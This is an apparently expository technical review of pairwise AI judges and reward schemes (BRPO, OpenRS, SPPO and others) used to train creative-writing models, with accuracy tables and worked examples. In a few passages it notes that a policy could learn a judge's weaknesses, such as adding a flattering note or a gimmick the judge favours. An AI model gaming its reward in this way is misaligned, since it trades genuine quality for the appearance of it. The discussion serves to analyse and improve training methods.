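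Claude had tended to prefer the first response. After the cold start, the new judge tended to prefer the second, even though its examples were perfectly balanced. Reinforcement learning on balanced pairs then brought the average share of verdicts for each position close to 50%, but the share still varied from one batch to the next.

To steady it, Jia and colleagues gave a correct verdict less weight if it went with the current fashion and more if it went against it. Suppose that 60 of the 100 verdicts in a batch favour the first text and 40 favour the second. The weights are:

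correct verdict, preferred text first: 40 / 50 = 0.8

correct verdict, preferred text second: 60 / 50 = 1.2

The algorithm multiplies the advantage by these weights, so an advantage of +1 becomes +0.8 or +1.2. Correct verdicts that favour the second text get the larger weight until the batch is even again, when both weights return to 1. Wrong verdicts keep their original advantages. The weighting visibly reduces the swings in the published training curves.

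A judge can produce a balanced batch and still decide by position, though. For example, if it always picked the first text for poems and the second for stories, a batch with equal numbers of each would be balanced at 50% even though the judge ignored quality. Testing whether a verdict depends on position requires swapping the texts and judging them again. Jia and colleagues did this to select the cold-start examples, but they report only batch-level balance for the finished judge.

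### When training stopped

GRPO learns nothing from a pair if the critiques in the group all reach the right verdict or all reach the wrong one. Jia and colleagues therefore discarded such pairs and drew new ones until the batch was full. As training went on, the judge's verdicts on each training pair became more uniform, and the share of pairs discarded rose above 95%. At that rate, filling a batch with 100 useful pairs requires judging about 2,000 pairs several times each.

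The team stopped training early because of the cost. Accuracy on the test set had not clearly levelled off, and they describe the judge they went on to use as probably below its potential. Harder pairs might have kept the training going for longer, because the judge's verdicts on them are less likely to be unanimous. The scalar model's filter had removed many of those pairs at the start.

### How accurate was it?

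Jia and colleagues tested the judge on two of their own sets of paired Chinese texts, where random guessing would be right half the time. One set has 1,036 pairs of essays, workplace texts and literary pieces, and the other has 831 pairs of everyday writing such as text messages and social media posts.

| Judge | Cultural and creative writing | Everyday writing | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model, 200,000 pairs | 64.7% | 62.8% | 92.9% |
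| Pairwise judge, one verdict | 57.5% | 54.8% | 87.4% |
| Pairwise judge, eight votes | 59.2% | 57.6% | not reported |
| Skywork-Reward, general scalar model | 56.4% | 56.3% | 94.3% |
| INF-ORM, general scalar model | 56.6% | 54.0% | 95.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.0% | 46.8% | 84.2% |

The pairwise judge was only slightly more accurate than chance on writing. Each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points on the creative set and 1.7 on the everyday set, so the judge can't be distinguished from the two general scalar models. Jia and colleagues' own scalar model was clearly more accurate, by 7 to 8 points. They attribute this to its training data, since it learned from the full 200,000 pairs and the pairwise judge from about 10,000. That is plausible, but it means the comparison provides little evidence about which design is better.

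The results on RewardBench are more impressive, since the judge was trained to judge only Chinese writing and the benchmark is in English and mostly covers other things. But a high RewardBench score is weak evidence that a model judges writing well. INF-ORM got 95.1% of RewardBench right and no more than 57% of either writing set.

A generative judge samples its words partly at random, so it may reach different verdicts on the same pair. Taking the majority of eight verdicts instead of a single one raised accuracy by 1.7 points on the creative set and 2.8 points on the everyday set. This closed about a quarter of the gap to the scalar model on the creative set and about a third on the everyday set, but took eight times as much computation. Majority voting can remove only random errors, not a consistent bias.

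Jia and colleagues also trained a policy with two verdicts per comparison, rewarding a response only if it beat the anchor both times. The policy's score rose from 8.29 to 8.35 on WritingBench, a public benchmark scored out of 10, and from 3.84 to 3.86 on the team's own test. Gains this small could be due to chance. More surprisingly, the policy trained with the pairwise judge beat the one trained with the more accurate scalar model on the team's own test.

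### Writing the rules down

In 2026 the same group, Jia and colleagues, introduced the Open Rubric System (OpenRS), which uses an existing model as the judge instead of training one. The model is usually Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, an open model with 235 billion parameters. They object that a trained judge's standards are hidden in its parameters, and that it learns shortcuts from its training data and may lose some of its general ability to evaluate. A developer who disagrees with a trained judge also has to retrain it, instead of just editing a written guideline.

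The guideline, called a meta-rubric, is a set of instructions for writing criteria. Before looking at the two responses, the judge lists any limits that an answer must not cross, such as a safety rule or a maximum length. It then picks the one to five most important differences between the responses and turns them into weighted criteria. It compares the responses on each criterion from −2 (clearly worse) to +2 (clearly better), and software outside the judge calculates the weighted average. Breaking one of the initial limits counts for 100 points, which outweighs everything else.

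Suppose that farewell card A recalls how the cat slept on the owner's books, while card B is shorter and could be about any pet. The judge might produce this comparison:

| Criterion | Weight | A compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| Memories of this particular cat | 5 | +2 |
| Length suited to a card | 3 | −1 |
| Warmth | 2 | 0 |

The result is (5 × 2 − 3 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 10 = +0.7 in favour of A. Neither card receives its own score. Computing the sum outside the judge also prevents errors like those in the ant essay verdict, where the judge dropped a criterion's weight and got the total wrong.

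Looking for differences between the two responses first seems to help the judge. When it saw both responses but skipped that step, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 88.9% on RewardBench v2, a harder successor to RewardBench, and from 82.3% to 80.6% on the Chinese part of PPE Preference, which consists of users' votes on chatbot answers. When it had to write its criteria from the prompt alone, accuracy fell further, to 86.2% and 75.5%.

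Jia and colleagues improved the judge's guideline by search instead of training the judge. A smaller model proposed additions, deletions and changes, and the search kept the versions that made the judge agree most often with human choices on about 2,000 pairs. They also trained the smaller model during the search to propose better edits. With the original, expert-written guideline and the same prompt, the judge reached 85.4% on RewardBench v2 and 74.6% on PPE Preference, so the search accounts for a large part of the final result. For particular domains, people studied the judge's mistakes and approved changes by hand, which added 1.4 points on PPE Preference.

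### What the benchmark lead is worth

OpenRS averaged 89.4% over four benchmarks using a judge with 235 billion parameters, while the best open scalar model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.3%. Jia and colleagues also compared OpenRS running on Qwen3-8B with a scalar model built from Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million preference pairs.

| Benchmark | OpenRS, 235B | Best scalar model, 8B | OpenRS on Qwen3-8B | Scalar model from Qwen3-8B |
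|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 93.0% | 92.8% | 92.4% | 82.6% |
| JudgeBench | 91.6% | 80.0% | 89.5% | 73.4% |
| RewardBench v2 | 90.7% | 84.1% | 75.1% | 78.2% |
| PPE Preference, Chinese | 82.3% | 79.6% | 73.5% | 76.4% |
| Average | 89.4% | 84.3% | 82.6% | 77.6% |

At equal size, OpenRS has the higher average score because of its results on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge detects subtle errors behind a polished style, and JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. A judge that can reason step by step should do well on both. On PPE Preference, the benchmark closest to personal taste, the scalar model scores about 3 points higher.

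The accuracy figures also depend on how ties are counted. OpenRS judges every pair in both orders and labels it "Same" if the two verdicts contradict each other. On PPE Preference, the large judge labeled 20.1% of pairs "Same", yet its accuracy is 82.3%. These add up to more than 100%, so the ties can't all count as errors. If they were excluded, the judge picked the right response in about 66% of all pairs. Scalar models have to pick a winner in every pair, including the closest ones, so the benchmark favors OpenRS.

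The same doubt applies to the comparison with a pointwise version of OpenRS, which uses the refined guideline but scores each response alone. The pointwise version averaged 86.1% over the four benchmarks, 3.3 points less than the pairwise version. The gap was widest on PPE Preference, at 6.1 points. This fits the idea that comparison helps most with matters of taste, but the pairwise judge also declared the most ties on that benchmark.

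For writing, Jia and colleagues collected 1,000 real requests, each with two responses from different models, and had people choose between them. OpenRS reached 82.9% with its usual judge and 84.6% with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. RM-R1, a 32-billion-parameter judge trained to reason about preferences, reached 84.3%. Liu and colleagues' judge, trained with self-principled critique tuning, reached 75.9%, below the best scalar model's 79.1%. Jia and colleagues were still collecting results and drew no conclusions. So far, the figures give no reason to think that a written guideline beats training for a judge of writing. They suggest only that a large model with a good guideline can do about as well as a smaller trained one.

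### The guideline in policy training

Jia and colleagues then trained the same policy on the same data with three rewards. The policy's average score on five public benchmarks was 68.4 with a scalar reward model, 69.4 with the pointwise version of OpenRS and 71.3 with the pairwise version.

Almost three quarters of the pairwise version's gain over the scalar model came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model evaluates writing. The policy's score on it rose from 43.8 to 54.4. The average gain was about 1 point on the other four benchmarks, which cover instruction following, emotional understanding and factual knowledge, and the score for emotional understanding fell slightly. None of the five benchmarks measures whether people enjoy the policy's writing. Jia and colleagues also say the policy became more willing to take a stance and express feeling, but they support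 this with selected examples.

The share of ties may be the most useful figure from this run for creative writing. On the team's writing test, the judge labelled 14.7% of pairs "Same". During policy training, the share began at about 30% and rose to 45% by step 70. Jia and colleagues attribute the higher share to responses from one policy being more alike than responses from different models. By step 70, even a very large judge with a carefully tuned guideline could not give a stable verdict on nearly half of the comparisons meant to train the policy. A judge that saw each of those pairs once, in one order, would still have named a winner for most of them, and the policy would have learned from verdicts that depended on which text came first.

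Judging this way takes a lot of computing power. The judge ran on 128 graphics processors, and scoring took up 45% of each 48-minute training step, while writing the policy's responses took 33%. The team says the delay compared with a scalar model was small, but gives no timings for the scalar run.

### A judge trained on screenwriters' choices

*Rewarding Creativity*, published in January 2026 by another group at Alibaba, trains its judge. Its system, RLCS, continues stories from a plot outline, character profiles and the preceding events. Professional screenwriters compared more than 4,000 pairs of continuations. Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Pro then analysed each pair in both orders, and the researchers kept about 1,400 analyses in which Gemini agreed with the screenwriters both times.

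The cold start is therefore much like Writing-Zero's, but RLCS used the other pairs for reinforcement learning, with the screenwriters' choices as the right answers. The judge thus trained on the pairs that Gemini had trouble judging. RLCS also added pairs without human labels on which several leading models agreed whichever text came first. These extra pairs are cheap to label, but they can only teach the judge opinions that those models already share.

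The team also adjusted the reward according to the judge's confidence, which they measured by how spread out its word probabilities were. Correct verdicts count for 1.5 if the judge was unsure and 0.5 if it was confident. Wrong ones count for −1 if it was unsure and −1.5 if it was confident. Unlike Writing-Zero's margin rule, this reward penalizes overconfidence.

The researchers tested three sizes of judge on 500 pairs that screenwriters had compared.

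| Size of base model | Generative judge after imitation | After reinforcement learning | Scalar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 58.2% | 64.5% | 51.8% |
| 14 billion | 61.8% | 66.7% | 53.2% |
| 32 billion | 63.1% | 68.3% | 54.1% |

Reinforcement learning added about 5 or 6 points at every size, more than the difference between the 7- and 32-billion-parameter judges after that training. The largest judge scored higher than two commercial models not trained for this task, Claude 4 Sonnet (62.0%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (60.0%). With 500 pairs, each figure has a sampling error of about 2 points, so the order of the two larger judges is uncertain, but the lead over the scalar models is clear.

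In Writing-Zero, by contrast, the scalar model won. The amount of data may explain the difference. A scalar model has to learn what makes a story good from labels alone, while a generative judge can start from what the language model has already learned about plots and characters. Alibaba's scalar model had 200,000 pairs. On *LitBench*, where both designs had nearly 44,000 pairs, they tied. In *Rewarding Creativity*, with a few thousand human labels, the generative judge won easily. These were different tests in different languages, so the pattern is only suggestive. *Rewarding Creativity* is also unclear about its data. The main text describes screenwriters' labels, while an appendix attributes the training preferences to models such as Gemini.

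The team used the 32-billion-parameter judge to train a 72-billion-parameter story-writing model. Human annotators then compared its stories with those of other systems on 300 new prompts. They preferred its stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 59.1% of comparisons and Gemini's in 25.4%, and the rest were ties. The most informative comparison was with a version trained by the same method but with rewards from the scalar model. The version trained with the generative judge won 62.7% of those comparisons, so the more accurate judge produced the better writer here, unlike in Writing-Zero.

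### Judges since then

The commercial models in these comparisons are all old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which supplied Writing-Zero's critiques and served as its baseline, has had several successors, and Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro have successors too. A trained judge's lead over these models shows that training helped at the time, but not that a specialised judge would beat a leading model of late 2026.

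*UniCreative*, from Baidu in April 2026, suggests that a good judge may not need reinforcement learning. Its judge writes criteria for the request, then names a winner. The researchers trained it entirely by imitation on the *LitBench* story pairs and 6,000 pairs of short greetings, swapping the order of the two texts half the time. With 8 billion parameters it reached 80.7% on *LitBench*, against 68.8% for the same model before training and 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A version with 0.6 billion parameters reached 72.8%. The paper's caption describes these figures as agreement with commercial judges, but Claude's result matches the one that Fein and colleagues measured against readers' votes, so the figures probably measure agreement with those votes.

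Other developers still use a general model with a short prompt. During training in *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a Gemini model compares two stories on fit to the prompt, coherence, imagery, tension and substance, gives a brief justification and answers A or B. Its instructions warn it not to prefer a story merely for being shorter, and to check that its answer matches the story it argued for. These warnings suggest that a judge not trained for the task can make both mistakes.

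The models that developers choose as judges may also be a problem. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested models as judges of stories at successive stages of the training that turns a base model into an assistant. When asked which of two stories was more creative, both base models passed a basic competence check, but every version with further training failed it. Jia and colleagues built Writing-Zero's judge from a base model, while OpenRS uses a finished assistant. OpenRS's detailed criteria might avoid the problem with the word "creative", but none of these studies has tested that.

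## What changes when the baseline is another sample from the same group?

GRPO scores each response separately, then subtracts the group's mean score. Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), the algorithm behind Writing-Zero, instead picks one response from the group at random as the anchor and has the judge compare each response with it in the same prompt. BRPO uses the judge's verdict, +1 or −1, as the advantage.

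Using another sample as the baseline suits a pairwise judge, which cannot score responses individually. But a single response is a less steady baseline than the mean of sixteen, because it may be the best or worst of the group.

### From verdict to update

For each prompt, BRPO works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of G responses.
2. The algorithm picks one of them at random as the anchor.
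3. The judge reads each response together with the anchor and scores both.
4. A response gets +1 if it scores higher than the anchor and −1 otherwise. If the judge votes several times, the response has to win every vote to get +1.
5. The algorithm adds up these values and discards the prompt if wins or losses dominate too heavily.
6. In the groups that remain, every token of a response gets that response's +1 or −1 as its advantage, and the update makes the response more or less likely.

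BRPO doesn't subtract a mean or divide by a standard deviation. It also ignores the size of the judge's preference, so a card that beats the anchor by 0.1 points gets the same +1 reward as one that beats it by 5.

Using one response as the anchor mainly reduces the number of comparisons. In a group of 16, comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons, while comparing the other 15 responses with the anchor takes 15. In their later paper on the Open Rubric System, Jia and colleagues adapted BRPO to keep more detail from the judge's verdict. A response's reward is the judge's weighted score against the anchor, between −2 and +2, plus or minus a fixed amount for each requirement that software can check.

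### Five cards and five possible anchors

Suppose the policy writes five farewell cards, and the judge always ranks them A, B, C, D, E from best to worst. With C as the anchor, A and B get +1 while D and E get −1. With B as the anchor, only A gets +1. The table leaves out each anchor's comparison with itself.

| Anchor | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | +1 | – | −1 | −1 | −1 |
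| C | +1 | +1 | – | −1 | −1 |
| D | +1 | +1 | +1 | – | −1 |
| E | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | – |
| Average | +1 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The averages follow from how often each card wins:

average advantage = 2 × win rate − 1

Card B beats three of the other four, so its win rate is 0.75 and its average advantage is +0.5. These averages depend only on the order, so they would be the same if A and B were excellent and the rest terrible, or if all five were nearly identical.

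Card C's reward averages 0, but a real training step uses only one anchor, so C gets either +1 or −1 depending on which card that is. The policy will almost certainly never write exactly the same card again, so a later −1 for C won't undo an undeserved +1. Over training, the effects even out only on features that many cards share, such as opening with a memory of the cat.

The judge's mistakes weaken the averages further. Writing-Zero's judge was right on 57.5% of the creative test pairs. If it were right that often on every pair here, each average would shrink to 0.15 of its value, because 0.575 − 0.425 = 0.15. Card A would average +0.15 and get −1 in more than four draws out of ten. A signal this weak can still train a policy if the errors are random and there are enough prompts, but more prompts would reinforce any mistake the judge makes consistently.

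### Is the expected advantage really zero?

Jia and colleagues state that BRPO's advantages have an expected value of zero and therefore need no further normalisation. In the table, the advantages do average zero over all possible anchors, because each pair of cards appears twice with the roles reversed, contributing +1 once and −1 once.

A single row need not add up to zero. The row for anchor C adds up to 0, but the row for B adds up to −2 and the row for A to −4. GRPO's advantages add up to zero in every group, while BRPO's do so only on average over the random choice of anchor, and only if the judge always names a winner and names the same one when the cards swap roles.

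Ties break this condition, because a response that merely equals the anchor gets −1. So do split votes. Take two equally good cards and a judge that in effect flips a coin. With one vote, the expected advantage is 0. With two independent votes, the response wins both only a quarter of the time:

expected advantage = 0.25 × (+1) + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.5

With three votes it would be −0.75. The main Writing-Zero run used one vote, so the problem affects only the separate run with two votes. Jia and colleagues leave open whether responses with inconsistent votes should get 0 instead of −1.

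Position bias can shift the average in either direction. If the anchor always came second and the judge picked the first of two equal texts 60% of the time, responses as good as the anchor would average +0.2. The paper does not say whether the anchor comes first, second or in random order.

It also doesn't say how the anchor's comparison with itself counts. In the description, the judge compares the anchor with all responses in the group and the filter adds up all G values, which implies that the anchor gets a value too. A text can't be better than itself, so a literal reading of the rule gives it −1. The average over the five cards would then be −0.2, or −1/G in general. The Open Rubric System paper describes BRPO as comparing "every other response" with the anchor, which suggests that the anchor isn't compared with itself. A third possibility is that the judge reads the same text twice.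 Since it writes its critique by sampling, it might give one copy 8.1 and the other 7.9, and the anchor's advantage would then be nearly random.

Whichever is true, BRPO makes poor use of the anchor's comparisons. In a group of 16, the judge compares the anchor with 15 responses, and each of those responses only with the anchor. The anchor's standing in the group is therefore the best known, yet the anchor gets either a fixed penalty or nothing.

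### Why a shared offset does little harm

A non-zero average does not by itself bias training. If every response got −1 regardless of its content, training would be noisier but would not, on average, move in any direction.

Imagine a policy that can write only two cards, a plain one 80% of the time and a vivid one 20% of the time. An advantage of −1 pushes down whichever card the policy happens to write. It punishes the plain card four times as often, but each push is smaller, because the size of a push depends on how much probability lies elsewhere. For the plain card that is 0.2, and for the vivid card 0.8:

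average push towards the vivid card = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16

average push towards the plain card = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

The pushes cancel. This holds for any number of responses because their probabilities always add up to 1:

sum over responses of (probability × gradient of log probability) = gradient of (sum of probabilities) = gradient of 1 = 0

The policy samples the anchor independently of the other responses, so a strong anchor lowers all their expected rewards and a weak one raises them, without favouring any kind of response beforehand. A fixed reward of −1 for the anchor itself is similarly harmless, since the anchor gets it regardless of quality.

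Using another sample from the group as the anchor adds noise to the rewards. If the group is large and the judge is perfectly consistent, the variance of the rewards splits into three equal parts. One third reflects the rank of the response, which is what training should learn, another third reflects the strength of the anchor, and the rest comes from the particular pairing. Subtracting the group's mean from the verdicts would remove the anchor's third. With B as the anchor, the four other cards average −0.5, so A would get +1.5 and C, D and E would get −0.5 each. Jia and colleagues are right that BRPO doesn't need normalisation to avoid bias, but subtracting the mean would probably let it learn from fewer samples.

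The argument holds only if every response carries the same weight in the update. GRPO's original formula divides each response's contribution by its length, so a constant −1 penalizes a long response less per token than a short one, which on average pushes the policy towards longer texts. A later variant, DAPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead, which largely avoids this. Jia and colleagues give both formulas as background but don't say which one BRPO uses.

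The other limit is that some responses split the votes more often than others. Suppose card X has an even chance against every anchor, while card Y reliably beats half of the anchors and loses to the rest. Both win 50% of single votes. Under the two-vote rule, X wins both votes a quarter of the time and averages −0.5, while Y wins both half the time and averages 0. The rule thus rewards cards that get consistent votes, even if they win no more votes overall. A distinctive card might gain from this, but so might one with a gimmick that the judge consistently votes for.

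### What the filter discards

A very strong or very weak anchor gives nearly every response the same verdict. Jia and colleagues worry that such a group says little about which responses are better, and that the policy could overfit to superficial features of the anchor. BRPO therefore discards a prompt if:

|sum of the group's values| / G > 0.6

The algorithm keeps a group of 16 only if its sum is between −9.6 and 9.6. It keeps a group with 12 wins and 4 losses, which sums to +8, but drops one with 13 wins and 3 losses, which sums to +10. The groups it keeps therefore have 4 to 12 wins.

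When Jia and colleagues trained the judge, they filtered out unanimous groups because such groups contribute nothing to a GRPO update. In BRPO, a one-sided group does affect the update. If all 16 responses get −1, the update makes all 16 less likely, including the best one. BRPO's filter is therefore meant to prevent these one-sided updates rather than to save time.

How many groups the algorithm discards depends on the judge. If the judge ranks consistently, an anchor in fifth place loses to exactly four responses. If the anchor itself counts as a loss, the algorithm keeps groups whose anchor ranks from 5th to 13th. It discards those whose anchor ranks in the top four or the bottom three, which is 7 of 16 possible anchors, or 44%. Leaving out the anchor's own value lowers this to 6 of 16.

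If the judge instead flipped a coin, each of the 15 other responses would win half the time, and the number of wins would fall outside the range from 4 to 12 in only about 2% of groups. The filter therefore discards almost half of the groups judged by a perfect judge and nearly none of those judged at random, so passing it is no evidence that the verdicts are meaningful. Jia and colleagues report how many prompts the corresponding filter removed when they trained the judge, but not how many this one removed when they trained the policy. That figure would have been useful, because a very low discard rate could indicate that the judge was mostly guessing.

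With a consistent judge, the filter reduces the noise from extreme anchors, cutting the variance due to the anchor's strength from about 0.33 to 0.10. But responses have to be written and judged before the algorithm can discard them, so a full batch takes almost 1.8 times as many groups. Subtracting the mean would remove this noise without discarding anything, though it would not address the worry about odd features of the anchor.

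The filter also changes the average advantages. If it keeps only anchors ranked 5th to 13th, the top four cards beat every anchor. The fourth-best card's average advantage rises from +0.5 to +1, the same as the best card's. The policy then learns to beat a middling card and gets no extra reward for writing the best card instead of the fourth best.

### What the policy is trying to maximise

Leaving the filter aside, the five-card example extends to every response the policy might write. A response's expected advantage depends on its chance of beating another response drawn from the same policy. The update therefore moves the policy in the direction that increases:

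2 × P(a new response beats one from the current policy) − 1

The current policy, which supplies the anchors, has to stay fixed in this formula. Each update is chosen to make the responses more likely to beat the current anchors, without accounting for how it will change later ones. If the formula let the anchors improve along with the responses, there would be nothing to gain, because a policy's expected win rate against itself is always one half.

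The probability of winning also depends on the judge's preferences. If the judge prefers cards with a flattering note at the end, adding one raises the win rate, and the algorithm has no other measure of quality to offset this.

Researchers had studied this objective before BRPO. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, trained a model on its win rate against its own previous version. Their method, SPPO, samples several responses per prompt, has a preference model compare them with one another, and sets a target for each response:

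log(new probability / old probability) = η × (win rate − 1/2)

Here η controls the size of the step. The update raises the probability of a response that wins more than half its comparisons, lowers it for one that wins less than half, and leaves it unchanged at exactly half. Wu and colleagues point out that the 1/2 could be any constant that depends only on the prompt, because a shared offset does no harm.

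BRPO's average advantage, 2 × win rate − 1, is exactly twice the term in SPPO's brackets. Both methods therefore estimate the same quantity, up to that factor of two, but SPPO uses several comparisons and BRPO uses one. In the five-card example, SPPO's term for card C would be 0 every time, while BRPO reaches 0 only by averaging +1s and −1s. But BRPO needs far fewer calls to the judge, which matters when the judge writes a long critique for each one.

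### A reward curve that stays flat

Developers usually track a training run by plotting the average reward. The curve normally rises with a scalar reward model, though the writing may not be improving. With BRPO, it should stay flat even when the policy improves.

In the earlier example of the policy with two cards, suppose the vivid card always beats the plain one, and two cards of the same kind each win half the time. The vivid card becomes more common as training goes on.

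| Share of vivid cards | Average reward, vivid | Average reward, plain | Average over all cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.9 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 50% | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |

At first, a vivid card is nearly always compared with a plain one and wins. Later, it is mostly compared with cards as good as itself. By the last row the policy has improved enormously, but the average hasn't changed. The average stays the same because the chance of one response beating another and the chance of the reverse add up to 1, an identity that *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) states for preference games in general.

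If the average reward does move, it may move in the wrong direction. Under BRPO's rule, a tied response scores −1 and the anchor gains nothing. If 30% of comparisons are ties and the rest split evenly, the average reward is −0.30. In the Open Rubric System run, contradictory verdicts rose from about 30% of comparisons to 45%, which would have lowered the average reward to −0.45 under the same rule. A developer might think the run was failing, when the average had dropped because the judge more often couldn't tell which response was better.

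Progress therefore has to be measured against something outside the group. For this, Jia and colleagues trained a separate scalar reward model, Eval RM, on human preferences between earlier responses to 211 test prompts. On those prompts, the untrained base model scored 1.23 and Writing-Zero scored 3.84. The policy never received rewards from Eval RM, so it could not directly learn to exploit that model. But Eval RM was trained on responses to the same test prompts, and it is a scalar model, the kind of judge the method is supposed to replace. Jia and colleagues say its scores correlate strongly with human judgements.

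Wu and colleagues also tested SPPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instruction following in which a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and the win rate is corrected for length. SPPO raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's win rate by more than 11 points, to 28.5%. The training used the model's own responses, compared by a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters. So comparing a model's responses with each other can improve its results against an opponent that was not used in training, at least on general requests.

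An easier check would be to save a copy of the policy at the start of training and have the judge compare its cards with those from later versions. The later versions' win rate can rise, but because the check uses the same judge as training, it would also rise if the policy had only learned the judge's weaknesses.

### When preferences go round in circles

If every response has a fixed quality, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the moving baseline causes little trouble. A better response has a higher win rate than a worse one against any opponent, so a change in the policy alters the size of the rewards but not their order.

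With cyclic preferences the order can change. A cycle doesn't require anybody to be irrational. Suppose three readers rank three cards as follows:

- Reader 1: A, then B, then C
- Reader 2: B, then C, then A
- Reader 3: C, then A, then B

Each reader is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A judge that predicts the majority's choice will reproduce this cycle, so there is no best card. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that cyclic preferences are common across diverse populations. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) cites a theoretical result that they arise with high probability under one family of preference models. Neither argument shows how often judges of creative writing produce cycles, which is an empirical question.

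Game theory offers a different goal for these cases. Two copies of a language model each write a response, and the preferred response wins. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither side can win more often by changing its policy alone. Because the game is symmetric, both sides can use the same policy, and no other policy beats it more than half the time. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) calls this shared policy a minimax winner, and other work calls it a von Neumann winner. With the three cards, this policy writes each one a third of the time. Any card then wins a third of its contests, loses a third and faces an identical card in the rest, for a win rate of one half.

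Knowing that this solution exists is easier than reaching it. Suppose the policy starts with 50% A, 30% B and 20% C. Counting a meeting of identical cards as half a win, the win rates are:

A: 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55

B: 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35

C: 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60

C does best because it beats A, and A is so common. Under SPPO's ideal update with η = 1, A's share rises to about 53% in two rounds, then starts to fall as C becomes more common. Once C dominates, B begins to win, and once B dominates, A begins to win again. The policy never settles, and with a fixed step size each round takes it slightly further from the equal mixture.

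Wu and colleagues prove that, with suitably small steps, the average of the policies from all T rounds comes within a distance of equilibrium that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. To use that average, a developer would have to keep every version of the model and pick one at random for each request. In practice developers release a single checkpoint, often the last, and the theorem does not cover it. According to *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024), the guarantee in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likewise applies to an equal mixture of all the policies. The algorithm in *Direct Nash Optimization* also converges only on average.

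Other methods change the game or the opponent so that the last policy converges. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which gives the game a single equilibrium. Its algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a blend of itself and the reference model. This reduces cycling because the opponent changes less than the policy does, and the last policy approaches the equilibrium of the penalised game at a rate of 1/T. However, that equilibrium can differ from the original game's, and a strong penalty keeps it close to the reference model. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* claims that its last policy converges to the equilibrium of the original game.

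These proofs also make assumptions that don't hold when training a language model. The proof for Nash-MD treats the policy as a table with a separate probability for every possible response, but a language model can't change one response's probability without affecting others. Wu and colleagues note that Nash-MD has to be approximated token by token in practice, and their own theorem assumes that the model can match its target exactly. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that the last policy converges for a model with shared parameters, using a related self-play method, but notes that less is known about such models.

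BRPO has no such theorem. Its objective resembles that of the self-play methods, but Jia and colleagues don't present it as a way to find an equilibrium, and they evaluate individual trained models rather than mixtures of checkpoints. If the judge's preferences are close to a consistent ranking, the missing theorem matters little. If they contain cycles, BRPO could keep shifting the policy from one style to another while the reward curve stays flat. GRPO with a scalar reward model would not do this, because a scalar model trained equally on all three pairs would miss the cycle and give the cards the same score.

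## What should each response be compared with?

Writing-Zero compares each response with one randomly drawn sample from the same group. This requires few comparisons, but the reward depends on which sample is drawn. Other methods compare every response with every other one, run a tournament, or use texts from outside the group for comparison. The methods differ in how much judging they require, how much the rewards depend on chance, and how long the comparison can still distinguish responses as the policy improves.

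### What does a group of 16 cost?

For a group of G responses, the number of comparisons per prompt is easy to work out.

| Each response meets | Comparisons | With G = 16 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer anchor | G − 1 | 15 | Reward depends on the draw |
| Every other response | G(G − 1)/2 | 120 | High cost, contradictory verdicts |
| Opponents in a knockout tournament | G − 1 | 15 | One wrong verdict can eliminate the best response |
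| n fixed anchors | G × n | 128 with n = 8 | The policy can outgrow them |
| One strong outside text | G | 16 | The policy may almost never win |

Judging each pair in both orders doubles these numbers, and taking eight votes per pair multiplies them by eight. Fixed anchors need fewer comparisons than all pairs only if n is below (G − 1)/2, so at most seven anchors for 16 responses and three for 8. A sorting algorithm could rank 16 responses with at most 49 comparisons, but it relies on verdicts that never contradict one another.

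Methods that use fewer comparisons also give the algorithm less information. A single anchor splits the group into responses that beat it and responses that lose to it, and all the responses on one side get the same reward. If eight of 16 farewell cards beat a fixed anchor and eight lose, the anchor separates 8 × 8 = 64 of the 120 pairs. If 15 win and one loses, it separates only 15.

### Does an anchor wear out?

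Jia and colleagues rejected the policy's earlier outputs as anchors because the policy improves beyond them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *RRC*. Their method, Ranking-based Reward Construction, can compare each response with several texts written by a frozen model. They argue that anchors from the current policy make the standard shift during training, so a response of unchanged quality gets a lower reward as the anchors improve.

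Both frozen and peer anchors can be too weak to separate the responses in a group. If a frozen model wrote a plain farewell card and the policy now writes only better ones, all 16 cards win and GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, even if some are much better than others. A peer anchor comes from the same policy as its opponents, so it can't fall behind as the policy improves, but an unlucky draw can still produce an anchor that nearly every card beats.

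A short calculation shows when each problem is worse. If each response beats a fixed anchor with probability p, the anchor separates two responses when exactly one of them beats it:

share of pairs separated = 2p(1 − p)

A peer anchor separates two other responses only if its quality falls between theirs. Each of the three responses is equally likely to be the middle one in quality, so a peer anchor separates a third of the pairs on average, at every stage of training.

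| Chance of beating the fixed anchor | Pairs it separates | Chance that all 16 responses win |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | under 0.1% |
| 79% | 33% | 2% |
| 90% | 18% | 19% |
| 95% | 10% | 44% |
| 99% | 2% | 85% |

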